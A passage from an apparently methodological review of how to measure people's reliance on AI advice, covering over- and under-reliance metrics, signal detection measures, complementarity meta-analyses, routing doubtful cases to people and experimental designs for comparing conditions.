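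Thirteen of the 22 studies measured over-reliance, but only eight measured under-reliance. In the example, researchers who measured only over-reliance would report a 27-point fall and miss that under-reliance had doubled.

The appropriateness view also leaves out cases where a counter-argument makes people doubt an answer on which they and the AI agree. In the example, the counter-argument leads people to abandon 28 right answers and correct 12 wrong ones, which lowers accuracy by a net 1.6 points. Researchers who analyse only disagreements should report these changes separately.

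Most of these measures suit a choice between fixed answers. For numerical estimates, researchers can use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

Someone who first estimates 100, receives advice of 200 and settles on 130 has given the advice a weight of 0.3 (30/100). The review's appendix swaps the numerator and denominator of this fraction.

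### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

The appropriateness view comes from Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, who proposed a pair of measures:

relative AI reliance (RAIR) = wrong first answers corrected after right advice / wrong first answers followed by right advice

relative self-reliance (RSR) = right first answers kept after wrong advice / right first answers followed by wrong advice.

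Someone who always recognized which answer was right would score 100% on both RAIR and RSR. In the example, RAIR is 70% with ordinary advice (168 of 240) and 50% with objections (120 of 240). RSR is 50% with ordinary advice (70 of 140) and 80% with objections (112 of 140).

RAIR and RSR have to be read together, as Schemmer and colleagues' experiment illustrates. About 200 people judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, and the AI advice they received was wrong on half of them. When the researchers highlighted the words that had influenced the AI, RAIR rose from 29.6% to 38.9% (p = 0.05), while RSR did not change significantly (71.9% and 69.5%).

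They take the 71.9% as a sign that people could recognize wrong advice. But the same group also kept about 70% of its wrong answers when the advice was right. A simpler explanation is that these people usually kept their first answer, whatever the AI advised.

People can have high self-reliance and still judge advice very poorly. In the disease experiment by von Felten and colleagues, average RSR was higher with the biased AI, which suggested dengue too often, than with the balanced one (75% versus 58%), but average RAIR was much lower (12% versus 55%). With the biased AI, people gave up right answers after wrong advice more often (25%) than they corrected wrong answers after right advice (12%).

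Many design changes raise either relative AI reliance (RAIR) or relative self-reliance (RSR) and lower the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised RAIR but lowered RSR compared with explanations that only showed which features mattered. Both effects are consistent with the examples making people follow the AI more in general.

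### How the AI's error rate changes the verdict

Over-reliance and under-reliance in the traditional sense are enough to calculate accuracy when there are two possible answers. If the AI is right in a share p of cases, O is over-reliance and U is under-reliance, then

accuracy = p × (1 − U) + (1 − p) × (1 − O).

In the example, this gives 0.8 × 0.91 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 79.8% with ordinary advice and 0.8 × 0.815 + 0.2 × 0.62 = 77.6% with objections.

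The objections raise accuracy by an average of 27 points on cases where the AI's advice is wrong and lower it by an average of 9.5 points where the advice is right. If these effects stay fixed and p is the share of cases where the AI is right, the objections raise overall accuracy only when (1 − p) × 27 is greater than p × 9.5. This requires p to be below 27 / (27 + 9.5), or about 74%.

| AI is right in | AI-assisted accuracy | Counter-argued accuracy |
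|---|---|---|
| 50% of cases | 63.0% | 71.8% |
| 74% | 76.4% | 76.4% |
| 80% | 79.8% | 77.6% |
| 95% | 88.2% | 80.5% |

The share of seeded errors can therefore determine whether objections appear to help or hurt accuracy. Objections would raise accuracy by almost 9 points in a study where half of the advice was wrong, but lower it by 2 points in a hospital whose AI is right 80% of the time. After a study with seeded errors, researchers should put the real system's error rate into the formula and report the break-even point.

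This adjustment is approximate because the rates may change with the number and kind of errors. If the real system's accuracy is close to the break-even point, the adjusted result is too imprecise to determine whether to use the objections.

Whether objections are worthwhile also depends on how much harm each error does. With objections, people follow wrong advice 54 fewer times (76 instead of 130) but reject right advice 76 more times (148 instead of 72). Objections are therefore worthwhile if following wrong advice does more than about 1.4 times as much harm as rejecting right advice (76 / 54). But in medicine, the harm usually depends on whether doctors miss a disease or treat a healthy person, and either error can come from trusting the AI too much or too little. It is better to score the final decisions by the harm that the researchers assigned to each kind of wrong decision when they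 stated the decision problem.

### Separating judgment from willingness

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals, separates better judgment of advice from a general reluctance to follow it. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it to cases where the person and the AI first disagree. The hit rate H is how often people follow right advice, and the false alarm rate F is how often they follow wrong advice. With two possible answers, H equals RAIR and F equals 1 − RSR. Then

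d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)].

The function z converts a proportion to a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The measure d′ describes how well people tell right advice from wrong, and it is zero if they follow both equally often. The measure c describes their general willingness to follow advice, and it is negative if they tend to accept it and positive if they tend to reject it.

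| | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted | 70% | 50% | 0.52 | −0.26 |
| Counter-argued | 50% | 20% | 0.84 | +0.42 |

By these measures, the objections improved people's judgment of the advice but also made them reluctant to follow it. Because the AI was more accurate than the participants, that reluctance lowered accuracy more than the better judgment raised it. If d′ had risen to 0.84 while c stayed at −0.26, people would have followed 75% of right advice and 44% of wrong advice. Their accuracy would have been about 82% if they had also kept their answers when the AI agreed with them. A researcher who saw only the fall in accuracy might have abandoned the method instead of presenting the objections in a less discouraging form.

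The best value of c depends on the situation. As *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) explains for alarms, the best threshold for responding depends on how common real signals are, how well the detector recognizes them and what each error costs. For advice, if both kinds of error cost the same,

best c = ln(h / a) / d′,

where h is the number of disagreements in which the person is right and a the number in which the AI is right. For the counter-argued group this is ln(140 / 240) / 0.84, or about −0.64. Its actual value of +0.42 was much too cautious.

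Real participants often err in this direction too. Berger and colleagues analysed ten datasets with over 41,000 judgments, in which the AI was right 77% of the time on average. When the AI disagreed with them, people adopted its answer in only 34% of cases where it was right and rejected it in 80% of cases where it was wrong. These averages correspond to a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about +0.63, so people were poor at telling right advice from wrong and too reluctant to follow advice overall. A counter-argument that encourages more rejection is likely to make such participants' decisions worse.

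Some of those datasets had no first answers, so Berger and colleagues estimated the rates by comparing advised people with an unaided group. If 40% of unaided people disagree with the AI on a case and 30% of advised people do, a quarter of the possible switches took place. The estimate is unreliable when few people judge each case.

Signal detection analysis also needs enough trials with wrong advice. A participant who sees two wrong recommendations and rejects both has a false alarm rate of zero, for which z is infinite. Researchers can pool participants' responses or use a statistical model that estimates everyone's rates together. The formulas for d′ and c assume that the evidence for right advice varies as much as the evidence for wrong advice, which may not be true.

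A simpler check is to compare how a design change affects people's use of right and wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised the share of appropriate responses by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the effect on how often people followed advice did not differ significantly between right and wrong advice. The researchers therefore warn against treating the gain as evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

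### What a rational person would do with the same information

The AI-assisted group was 79.8% accurate, just below the AI's 80%, so its members would have done slightly better by always following the AI. Yet by the traditional measure, they over-relied on the AI in 65% of the cases where it was wrong. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) attribute this conflict to the traditional definition of over-reliance, which judges each decision by information that nobody had when making it. They instead compare people with a rational decision-maker who has the same information and can choose either the person's first answer or the AI's.

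Their reliance level, γ, is the probability that someone chooses the AI's answer when it differs from their own. In the example it equals the switch fraction, 62.6% with ordinary advice and 38.9% with objections. The appropriate level, γʳ, is the rational decision-maker's reliance level. People over-rely if γ is greater than γʳ and under-rely if it is smaller. The framework compares scores using these quantities:

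rational baseline R₀ = the higher of the first answers' score and the AI's score

rational benchmark R = the highest expected score from choosing between the two answers case by case

value of combining them Δ = R − R₀.

Suppose first that nothing about a case indicates whether the person or the AI is more likely to be right. When their answers differ, the AI is right 63% of the time (240 of 380), so a rational decision-maker would always follow it. The appropriate reliance level is therefore 100%, and both groups rely on the AI too little. The benchmark is 80%, the same as the baseline, so Δ is zero.

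Schemmer and colleagues similarly argue that if the AI's errors are random and people cannot recognize them, people should always follow either the AI or their own judgment, whichever is more accurate on average.

But the participants in the example followed right advice more often than wrong advice, so they must have had some way to tell the two apart. Suppose the cases are scans and image quality matters. Of the 380 disagreements, 140 involve sharp images, and the person is right in 100 of these. The other 240 involve blurred images, and the AI is right in 200. A rational decision-maker trusts the person on sharp images and the AI on blurred ones. The benchmark rises to 86%, Δ is 6 points, and the appropriate reliance level is 63% (240 of 380). The AI-assisted group now relies on the AI almost exactly as often as it should, and only the counter-argued group under-relies.

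Guo and colleagues then divide the shortfall into two parts. Let B be the score people actually achieve and Rᵐ the best score a rational decision-maker could achieve while following the AI exactly as often as they do. Then

reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / Δ

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) / Δ.

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss from following it in the wrong cases.

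| | AI-assisted | Counter-argued |
|---|---|---|
| Rational benchmark, R | 86.0% | 86.0% |
| Best score at the group's reliance level, Rᵐ | 85.9% | 79.9% |
| Actual score, B | 79.8% | 77.6% |
| Reliance loss | 2% | 102% |
| Discrimination loss | 101% | 38% |

The losses in each column add up to more than 100% because both groups scored below the baseline. People with ordinary advice followed the AI about the right number of times, but often in the wrong cases. People with objections were better at choosing when to follow it but followed it far too rarely. Most of their discrimination loss comes from changing answers on which they and the AI had agreed, which the framework's rational decision-maker cannot do.

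Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered questions from a law school admission test, and the original researchers suspected that explanations had caused over-reliance. People followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of their lost performance came from following the AI on the wrong questions, so advising them to trust it less would hardly have helped.

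In the experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, participants predicted whether defendants would be rearrested. Those who followed the sequential protocol, answering before they saw the AI's prediction, were about as accurate as those who saw it immediately. In the reanalysis, the sequential group had a smaller reliance loss but a slightly larger discrimination loss. Asking for a first answer seems to have brought the amount of reliance closer to ideal without helping people choose when to rely on the AI.

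The benchmark is hard to estimate because researchers rarely know every clue on the screen. If they treat each case as unique, the rational decision-maker picks the right answer whenever either the person or the AI has it. In the example, that gives an accuracy of 94%, which nobody could achieve. Guo and colleagues use this as an upper limit and get a lower one by grouping similar cases and learning which answer to trust in each group. The losses can vary widely between these limits, so researchers should report both. The losses are undefined if Δ is zero and too unstable to be useful if it is tiny.

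### Confidence and calibration

Someone who is unsure can ask a colleague or order another test, so it matters whether people know when they might be wrong. Participants are well calibrated if their confidence matches how often they are right. The simplest measure is

overconfidence = average confidence − accuracy.

This can be zero even if people are overconfident on hard cases and underconfident on easy ones. The Brier score, here applied to confidence f and result o (1 if right, 0 if wrong), avoids the problem:

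Brier score = average of (f − o)².

When researchers group answers by the confidence reported, the score splits into three parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty.

Miscalibration is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy within the groups. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's accuracy and overall accuracy, so it is high if people are right much more often when they feel sure than when they feel unsure. Uncertainty is overall accuracy multiplied by the overall error rate.

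Suppose the AI-assisted group reports 90% confidence in every answer and has a Brier score of 0.172. The counter-argued group reports 90% confidence in 600 answers, of which 86% are right, and 65% confidence in 400 answers, of which 65% are right. Its Brier score is better, at 0.164, even though its accuracy is lower. The objections have helped people recognize their doubtful answers, much as writing an opposing reason did in Koriat and colleagues' experiment. A hospital that sends doubtful cases to a second reader might accept slightly less accurate first readings if they better identify which cases are doubtful.

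These measures require researchers to ask for confidence as a percentage. Many studies instead use a seven-point scale, which can show whether confidence rises but not whether it is justified. Tsuchiya and Baba found that average confidence on such a scale rose significantly after AI advice in most conditions, from 3.50 to 3.81 in one of them. The increase may have been reasonable when the advice was right, but the average alone can't show this, so researchers should report confidence separately for right and wrong final answers.

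If participants report their confidence before and after the advice, researchers can also measure how an objection affects people who keep their answer. Someone whose confidence falls from 95% to 60% has taken the objection seriously, although that person counts as unmoved in the switch fraction.

### Decision time and workload

Researchers should measure the time from when the case appears until the participant gives a final answer, including time spent reading advice and objections. Because a few participants leave their screens for long periods, the median describes a typical decision better than the average. The average is still useful for calculating staff costs if researchers decide beforehand how to treat long pauses.

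Time becomes easier to weigh against accuracy when researchers calculate the price of each additional right answer:

extra time per additional right answer = extra time per case / gain in accuracy.

If an objection adds 30 seconds to every case and raises accuracy by 2 percentage points, each additional right answer takes 1,500 seconds, or 25 minutes. That may be worthwhile for a cancer diagnosis but far too long for sorting news items. The calculation makes sense only if accuracy rises. If it is uncertain whether the gain is above zero, the time per additional right answer is uncertain too.

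To measure workload, researchers can ask participants how mentally demanding the task was or use a longer questionnaire such as the NASA Task Load Index, which also covers time pressure, effort and frustration. Only five of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review measured mental demand. A counter-argument is supposed to make people think, so high demand is not in itself a failure. But if it tires people, their accuracy may fall later in the session, so researchers should compare early and late cases. They should also count how many people drop out of each condition, since those who found it most demanding may quit before answering the questionnaire.

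### Why stated trust is not a measure of reliance

Schemmer and colleagues distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour. Someone may distrust a bank advisor and still decide that following the advice is the best option. Asking people how much they trust an AI is therefore easier than recording what they do with its advice, but it does not measure reliance.

Stated and actual reliance are related, but not closely enough for one to replace the other. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they would rely more on the AI did follow its advice more often (a correlation of 0.425), but their statements explained only 18% of the variation in what they did. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, average trust on a questionnaire was nearly the same without explanations (4.45 out of 7) as with them (4.40), although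 RAIR differed by 9 points.

Even if ratings of trust in the system as a whole correlated perfectly with how often people follow advice, they wouldn't show whether people follow the right advice. Trust questions are still useful for studying whether people would choose to use a system. Researchers should ask them after the last case, so that they don't make participants more suspicious during the task.

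### Choosing one primary outcome

With so many measures, researchers could find one that favours the counter-argument, so they should choose a single primary outcome before the study starts. For most studies, this should be the average score of the final decisions over all cases, under the scoring rule that participants were given. If every error carries the same penalty, this is accuracy. The average score reflects how often an objection leads people to reject wrong advice, how often it leads them to reject right advice, and any changes to answers on which they and the AI agreed. It also requires no first answer, so researchers can use it to compare all three conditions.

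The AI should make errors as often as the system that people will use. If the researchers deliberately add extra errors, they should state the real error rate in advance and use the score adjusted to that rate as the primary outcome. Alongside the primary outcome, they should always report both over-reliance and under-reliance as secondary outcomes, with the denominator for each.

A psychologist who wants to know whether objections improve people's judgment of advice could reasonably choose d′ instead. In the example, the psychologist would correctly report that d′ improved from 0.52 to 0.84. But a hospital could not conclude from this that its doctors would make better decisions, because accuracy fell in the same data.

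## Testing whether people with AI beat the better of the two alone

Many studies show only that people with AI do better than people alone. Readers can easily mistake this for complementarity, which also requires doing better than the AI alone.

An experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong shows how. Participants either judged whether hotel reviews were fake or classified photographs of birds, with the same interface and an equally accurate AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, give the results:

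| | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

AI raised people's accuracy by 14 percentage points on the hotel reviews and by 9 points on the birds, but people with AI beat both people alone and the AI alone only on the birds. A travel website that knew only about the 14-point gain might hire people to work with the AI, even though the AI alone would classify more reviews correctly.

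Helping people is still the relevant goal where the law requires a person to decide. Vaccaro and colleagues add that people may be worth including if they prevent rare but very harmful errors, even if average accuracy falls somewhat.

### What past experiments found

Vaccaro and colleagues found 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that reported how well people, the AI and the combination each performed. These experiments provided 370 effect sizes. The measure, Hedges' g, is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. If participants' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of −0.23 means a loss of 2.3 points.

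The table gives the average g for people with AI, with 95% confidence intervals.

| | Against people alone | Against the better of the two |
|---|---|---|
| All experiments | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) |
| Decision tasks | +0.65 (0.54 to 0.76) | −0.27 (−0.44 to −0.10) |
| Creation tasks | +0.52 (0.11 to 0.93) | +0.19 (−0.09 to 0.48) |
| AI stronger than people | +0.74 (0.63 to 0.85) | −0.54 (−0.71 to −0.37) |
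| People stronger than AI | +0.40 (0.25 to 0.54) | +0.46 (0.28 to 0.65) |

On average, people did clearly better with AI than without it, but the combination did worse than the better of people or AI alone. The gain over people alone is probably somewhat overestimated, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that journals favour studies reporting such gains. They found no such signs for the comparison with the better of the two.

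The −0.23 compares people using AI with the better of the two alone. Compared with AI alone, the average was +0.30 (−0.03 to 0.62), because people alone did better than AI alone in about a third of the comparisons. The results also varied a lot. In decision tasks scored by accuracy, the combination beat the better of the two in 140 of 315 comparisons.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it. That may be true, but the table is weak evidence for it. In experiments where people were stronger than the AI, they only had to improve on their own score to beat the better of the two. Both figures in the last row therefore describe the same comparison and differ only because of the statistical model. Where the AI was stronger, its advice helped people even more, but not enough for them to match its score.

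The same problem affects the result for creation tasks, which included summarizing social media posts and generating images, according to MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024). The combination beat the AI alone by 1.07 on these tasks, so the AI alone was usually worse than the human alone. Only 34 effect sizes came from creation tasks, and AI has become much better at writing and drawing since 2023.

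### Newer AI systems

The early results seemed to improve over time. The average advantage of people with AI over the better of the two alone was −0.56 for experiments published in 2020, −0.47 for 2021, +0.01 for 2022 and +0.11 for 2023. It was lowest with simple statistical models, at −0.59, and close to zero with deep learning systems.

Generative AI has not continued that trend. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI, and by 26 October 2026 they had 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (effect size +0.53, interval 0.45 to 0.61) but worse than the better of the two alone (−0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). Leaving out unusual experiments reduced the loss to −0.20. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the agents' errors may remain.

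Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes came with a score for AI alone. The rest, more than nine in ten, can't show whether people with AI did better than AI alone, even though the missing score is usually easy to obtain.

Both analyses cover older AI than people use now. The search for the 2024 analysis ended in mid-2023, and the update includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear. The finding that AI helps people probably still holds, since in the update stronger AI helped more. But better models alone will not produce complementarity, because a better AI also raises the score that the combination has to beat. In Goh and colleagues' diagnosis trial, GPT-4 alone outscored physicians who were using it. A hospital should test the current version on its own cases and compare the result with its doctors' scores, rather than take −0.23 or −0.35 as a forecast for its own system.

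### Whether people had a chance to learn

People may use advice badly in these experiments because they usually don't find out when it was wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis. The typical study had one session, no practice and about 30 cases. Only 10 of the 74 told participants the right answers.

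| | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | +0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) |
| Studies where the AI explained its advice | +0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |

These figures are again effect sizes (g) comparing people with AI against the better of the two alone, here with 95% credible intervals. The difference between having feedback and not having it is largest where the AI explained its advice, possibly because feedback lets people learn which explanations come with right answers, while without it they can only judge whether an explanation sounds convincing.

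The evidence is tentative. Both averages with feedback could be zero, and the one for explained advice comes from only 24 effect sizes. None of the studies assigned feedback at random, so the ten that gave it may have differed from the rest in other ways. But the direction of the results stayed the same when Berger, Burton and colleagues adjusted for other study features, one at a time.

A new experiment could settle the question by giving feedback to a random half of the participants in every condition. This should include the unaided condition, because feedback can also raise unaided accuracy. Researchers should also report results from the later cases separately, because an average over the whole session includes the time when people were still learning.

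### When complementarity is possible

People with AI can beat the better of the two alone only if the person and the AI make different errors and there is some way to tell whose answer to take when they disagree.

Suppose that people are right on 70% of cases and the AI on 80%. How often at least one of them is right depends on the correlation φ between their errors. If h is people's accuracy and a is the AI's, then

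both right = h × a + φ × √[h(1 − h) × a(1 − a)].

The other shares follow by subtraction:

| Correlation φ | Both right | Only people right | Only AI right | Both wrong | At least one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 56% | 14% | 24% | 6% | 94% |
| 0.4 | 63% | 7% | 17% | 13% | 87% |
| 0.76 (the maximum) | 70% | 0% | 10% | 20% | 80% |

The last row leaves no room for improvement on the AI's 80%. The others do, but people still have to find the right cases. If the final answer is the person's in a share x of the cases where only the person is right, and in a share y of those where only the AI is right, then

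gain over AI alone = x × (only people right) − y × (only AI right).

With a correlation of 0.4, this is positive only if x is more than 2.5 times y. For example, someone who overrules the AI in half of the cases where they alone are right must overrule it in less than a fifth of the cases where the AI alone is right. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) also concludes, more generally, that a gain can arise only if disagreements are resolved in favour of whoever is right.

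For numerical estimates, the simplest way to combine two answers is to average them. Suppose that a forecaster's typical error is 10 and the AI's is 8, and that neither tends to guess too high or too low. The typical error of the average is

√[(10² + 8² + 2 × ρ × 10 × 8) / 4],

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. That gives 6.4 if the errors are independent, 7.8 if ρ is 0.5 and 8.5 if ρ is 0.8. The average therefore beats the AI only when ρ is below about 0.57.

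Experts with similar training may well make errors that are too correlated for combining their answers to help. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) gives the example of two radiologists who are each right 75% of the time. If they trained at the same institution and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, no method of combining their answers by confidence is likely to beat either of them. If the correlation is 0.4, such a method could beat them both.

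Complementarity also depends on the AI's ability. According to *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), when people and the AI rely partly on the same information, a weak AI does more harm than good and a very strong one does better alone. Complementarity is possible only between those extremes, and the range shrinks as the information overlaps more. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that current models do not naturally meet the conditions for complementarity on real forecasting questions, and that prompting them to make different errors from people had little effect.

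### Sending doubtful cases to people

One way to decide whose answer to take is to use the AI's when it is confident and a person's when it isn't. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from the chatbot Gemini's answers to users. Trained raters had established whether each sentence was accurate. An AI fact-checker with a search engine judged each sentence up to 50 times, and its confidence was the share of its verdicts that agreed.

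The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences and people recruited online on 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right on only 60.5%, while a majority vote of several people was right on 71.3%. Using the people's vote on those sentences and the AI's verdict on the rest gave 89.3% accuracy. The gain over the AI alone is small because the vote replaced the AI's verdict on only 15% of the sentences, where it was 11 points more accurate. The gain is probably also slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences.

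Jain and colleagues then tested nine kinds of AI help on the doubtful sentences, each with a separate group. Without help, individual raters were right on 67.3% of the 280 sentences. Only a list of search results and quotations, with no verdict or reasoning, clearly improved accuracy, raising it to 73.3%. This evidence raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's hidden verdict was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped more when the verdict was right, but made people significantly less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong.

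Another group saw the AI argue for both verdicts, which resembles a counter-argument condition. These raters scored 64.9%, not significantly different from raters who had no help. They had twice as much text to read as any other group, and the researchers suspect that many ignored it.

Routing doubtful sentences to people reached 91.3% with the evidence and a majority vote. However, that round was open to earlier participants, so practice may explain some of the increase from 89.3%.

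A later round supports this suspicion. By then, unaided raters were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1%. Routing still beat the AI alone, but helping people no longer made a noticeable difference: accuracy was 90.3% when they had no help and 90.5% when they had the evidence. Showing the AI's full output with its confidence lowered accuracy on the doubtful sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. Researchers who test beginners in a single session could therefore recommend help that is useless or harmful a few months later. If they expect people to use a system regularly, they should test it again after users have practised, alongside an unaided group with as much practice.

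Routing has not worked as well elsewhere. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 3,957 questions from eight sets, on matters such as whether an AI was lying or planning something unsafe. Majority votes of three people were right on 62.5% of the questions, and Anthropic's model Sonnet was right on 65.3%. The majority was right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7%, so a perfect choice between the two would have been right on 78.0%.

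The researchers tried many rules for choosing between the two answers, setting them on some of the questions and testing them on others. Even when they counted only the best rule for each combination of method and question set, the results averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two alone. The models' confidence was a poor guide to which answer was right. When one answer was right and the other wrong, Sonnet stated more confidence in the right one only about 73% of the time.

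AI help also made people's answers less useful for correcting the AI. Without help, people were right on 36.7% of the questions Sonnet got wrong. When they saw three possible answers from Sonnet with reasons, this fell to 20.6%, although their overall accuracy hardly changed. Shi and colleagues did not assign the kinds of help at random, so some of the drop may have other causes.

### Combining independent answers by a fixed rule

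Even if people with AI beat the better of the two alone, this doesn't prove that showing them the advice was useful, because a fixed rule that combines the AI's answer with the answers of people who never saw it might do just as well. Researchers should therefore report the score of such a rule alongside the score of AI alone. A good rule is harder to beat than Guo and colleagues' rational baseline.

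A rule for combining one person's answer with one AI's can never beat the better of the two if it has only their answers and treats all cases alike. Whenever they disagree, it has to side with the same one. To do better, it needs more information, such as confidence ratings or a second person's answer. Berger and colleagues tested a rule that uses a second person on the ten datasets from which they calculated how people respond to advice. One person and the AI answer independently. If they agree, their answer is final, and if not, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie.

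If all errors are independent and both people have accuracy h, the rule's accuracy is

h × a + h × (1 − a) × h + (1 − h) × a × h.

The terms cover the cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where only the person is right and the tie-breaker agrees, and where only the AI is right and the tie-breaker agrees with the AI. If people are right 70% of the time and the AI 80%, as in the invented study that compared ordinary advice with objections, the rule's accuracy is 56 + 9.8 + 16.8 = 82.6%. That is higher than the 79.8% for people with ordinary advice and the 77.6% for people who also read objections.

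Real errors are correlated, because some cases are hard for everyone. In the ten datasets, tie-breakers chose the right answer in 71% of disagreements where the AI was right but in only 47% of those where it was wrong. People who saw the AI's advice were much better than the tie-breakers at rejecting it when it was wrong, but sided with the AI only about half as often when it was right. Since the AI was right in most disagreements, the tie-breaker rule still beat advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45 points on average (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27).

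The rule also beat advice with explanations in 11 of 16 comparisons. It did worse in three, all on fake hotel reviews, where unaided people were right only 51% of the time and tie-breakers did little better than chance.

Part of the rule's advantage may come from using more people. It needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, while each advised person worked alone. To test whether keeping people away from the advice helps, researchers should also give the advised group a second opinion, for example by asking another advised person whenever the first disagrees with the AI. If advised people then do as well as the rule, its advantage came from the second opinion.

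The comparison needs no new participants if the study has an unaided condition. For each case, researchers can pair every unaided participant with the AI's stored answer, use each of the other unaided participants in turn as the tie-breaker, and average the results. They should choose the rule before seeing the data and use separate cases to set any threshold or weight. First answers from a sequential protocol are a weaker substitute for unaided answers because people give them expecting advice.

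If the rule does as well as people with advice, and takes no more of people's time, then showing them the advice added nothing to accuracy. If people with advice do better, they must have learned something from the advice that the rule could not use, perhaps by checking the AI's reasons against the case. A hospital where a person must approve every decision can still use the rule, because the rule's final answer is always one that at least one person chose independently.

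The same test should be applied to the counter-argued condition, since reading objections also takes time. In the invented study, the first person and the AI disagree in 38% of cases. If a decision takes a minute, having a second person decide those cases adds about 23 seconds per case, averaged over all cases. An objection that takes 30 seconds to read adds 30 seconds to every case.

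## Assigning people and cases, and deciding how many are needed

After choosing the cases, conditions and measures, researchers decide which participants will judge which cases under which conditions. In a between-person design, each participant works under one condition, and researchers compare different people. In a within-person design, each participant works under all three, and researchers compare each person's judgments across conditions.

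### One condition each or all three

A within-person design, in which each radiologist works under every condition, needs far fewer participants than a between-person design. Some radiologists are better than others, and comparing each radiologist with themselves largely removes the noise those differences would add to every comparison.

The drawback is carry-over, where working under one condition changes how people behave under the next. Someone who has just read objections to 20 answers may keep looking for objections in the next 20 cases, where none are provided. The results for the AI-assisted condition then include part of the counter-argument's effect, which makes the counter-argument seem to add less than it does.

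People can change how often they follow an AI's advice after only a few cases. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, students learned the right answer after each conversation with an AI advisor. When an advisor that was always right disagreed with them, they adopted its answer 80% of the time in the first conversation and 95% in the fourth. With an advisor that was always wrong, the figure fell from 56% to 35%.

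A case's position in the session also affects how well people judge it, because they improve with practice, as Google DeepMind's raters did, and get tired. If every participant did the counter-argued cases last, researchers could not separate the effect of the objections from the effects of practice and fatigue.

Where participants are easy to find, each person should work under only one condition, because a counter-argument is meant to change how people think and nobody knows how long the change lasts. Where participants are scarce, as radiologists are, a within-person design may be the only feasible one.

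Judging a case doesn't change it, so every case should appear in every condition, whatever the design. Differences in difficulty between cases then cancel out when researchers compare the conditions (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017, *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*). When Jones and colleagues tried out their 30 questions on 90 students, the share who answered correctly ranged from 19% to 88% across the questions.

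### Rotating case sets and conditions

A within-person design needs a rotation, so that no condition gets the easiest cases or the most tired participants. Researchers divide the cases at random into three sets and the participants at random into three groups:

| | First block | Second block | Third block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Unaided, set A | AI-assisted, set B | Counter-argued, set C |
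| Group 2 | AI-assisted, set C | Counter-argued, set A | Unaided, set B |
| Group 3 | Counter-argued, set B | Unaided, set C | AI-assisted, set A |

Each condition comes first once, second once and third once, and each set of cases appears once under each condition. Nobody sees the same case twice, so remembering cases is not a problem.

But in this rotation, unless the unaided block comes first, it always comes right after the counter-argued block and so receives most of that block's carry-over. Adding three groups that work through the conditions in the reverse orders corrects this imbalance. *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (Von Felten, Müller and Schöning, 2026) used all six orders for its three conditions.

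Using all six orders doesn't remove carry-over that works mainly in one direction. Suppose that objections raise accuracy by 4 points, and that half of this benefit persists when people return to ordinary AI advice. In half of the orders, the AI-assisted block follows the counter-argued one, so its score is 2 points too high. The average measured benefit is then 3 points instead of 4. As a check, researchers can compare only the first blocks, because nobody has yet worked under another condition. That comparison uses only a third of the data, so it may be too imprecise to show whether carry-over affected the result.

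### The washout crossover in radiology

Radiology researchers often use a different within-person design, in which each reader sees every case both with and without AI. A gap between the sessions, called a washout, gives readers time to forget the cases.

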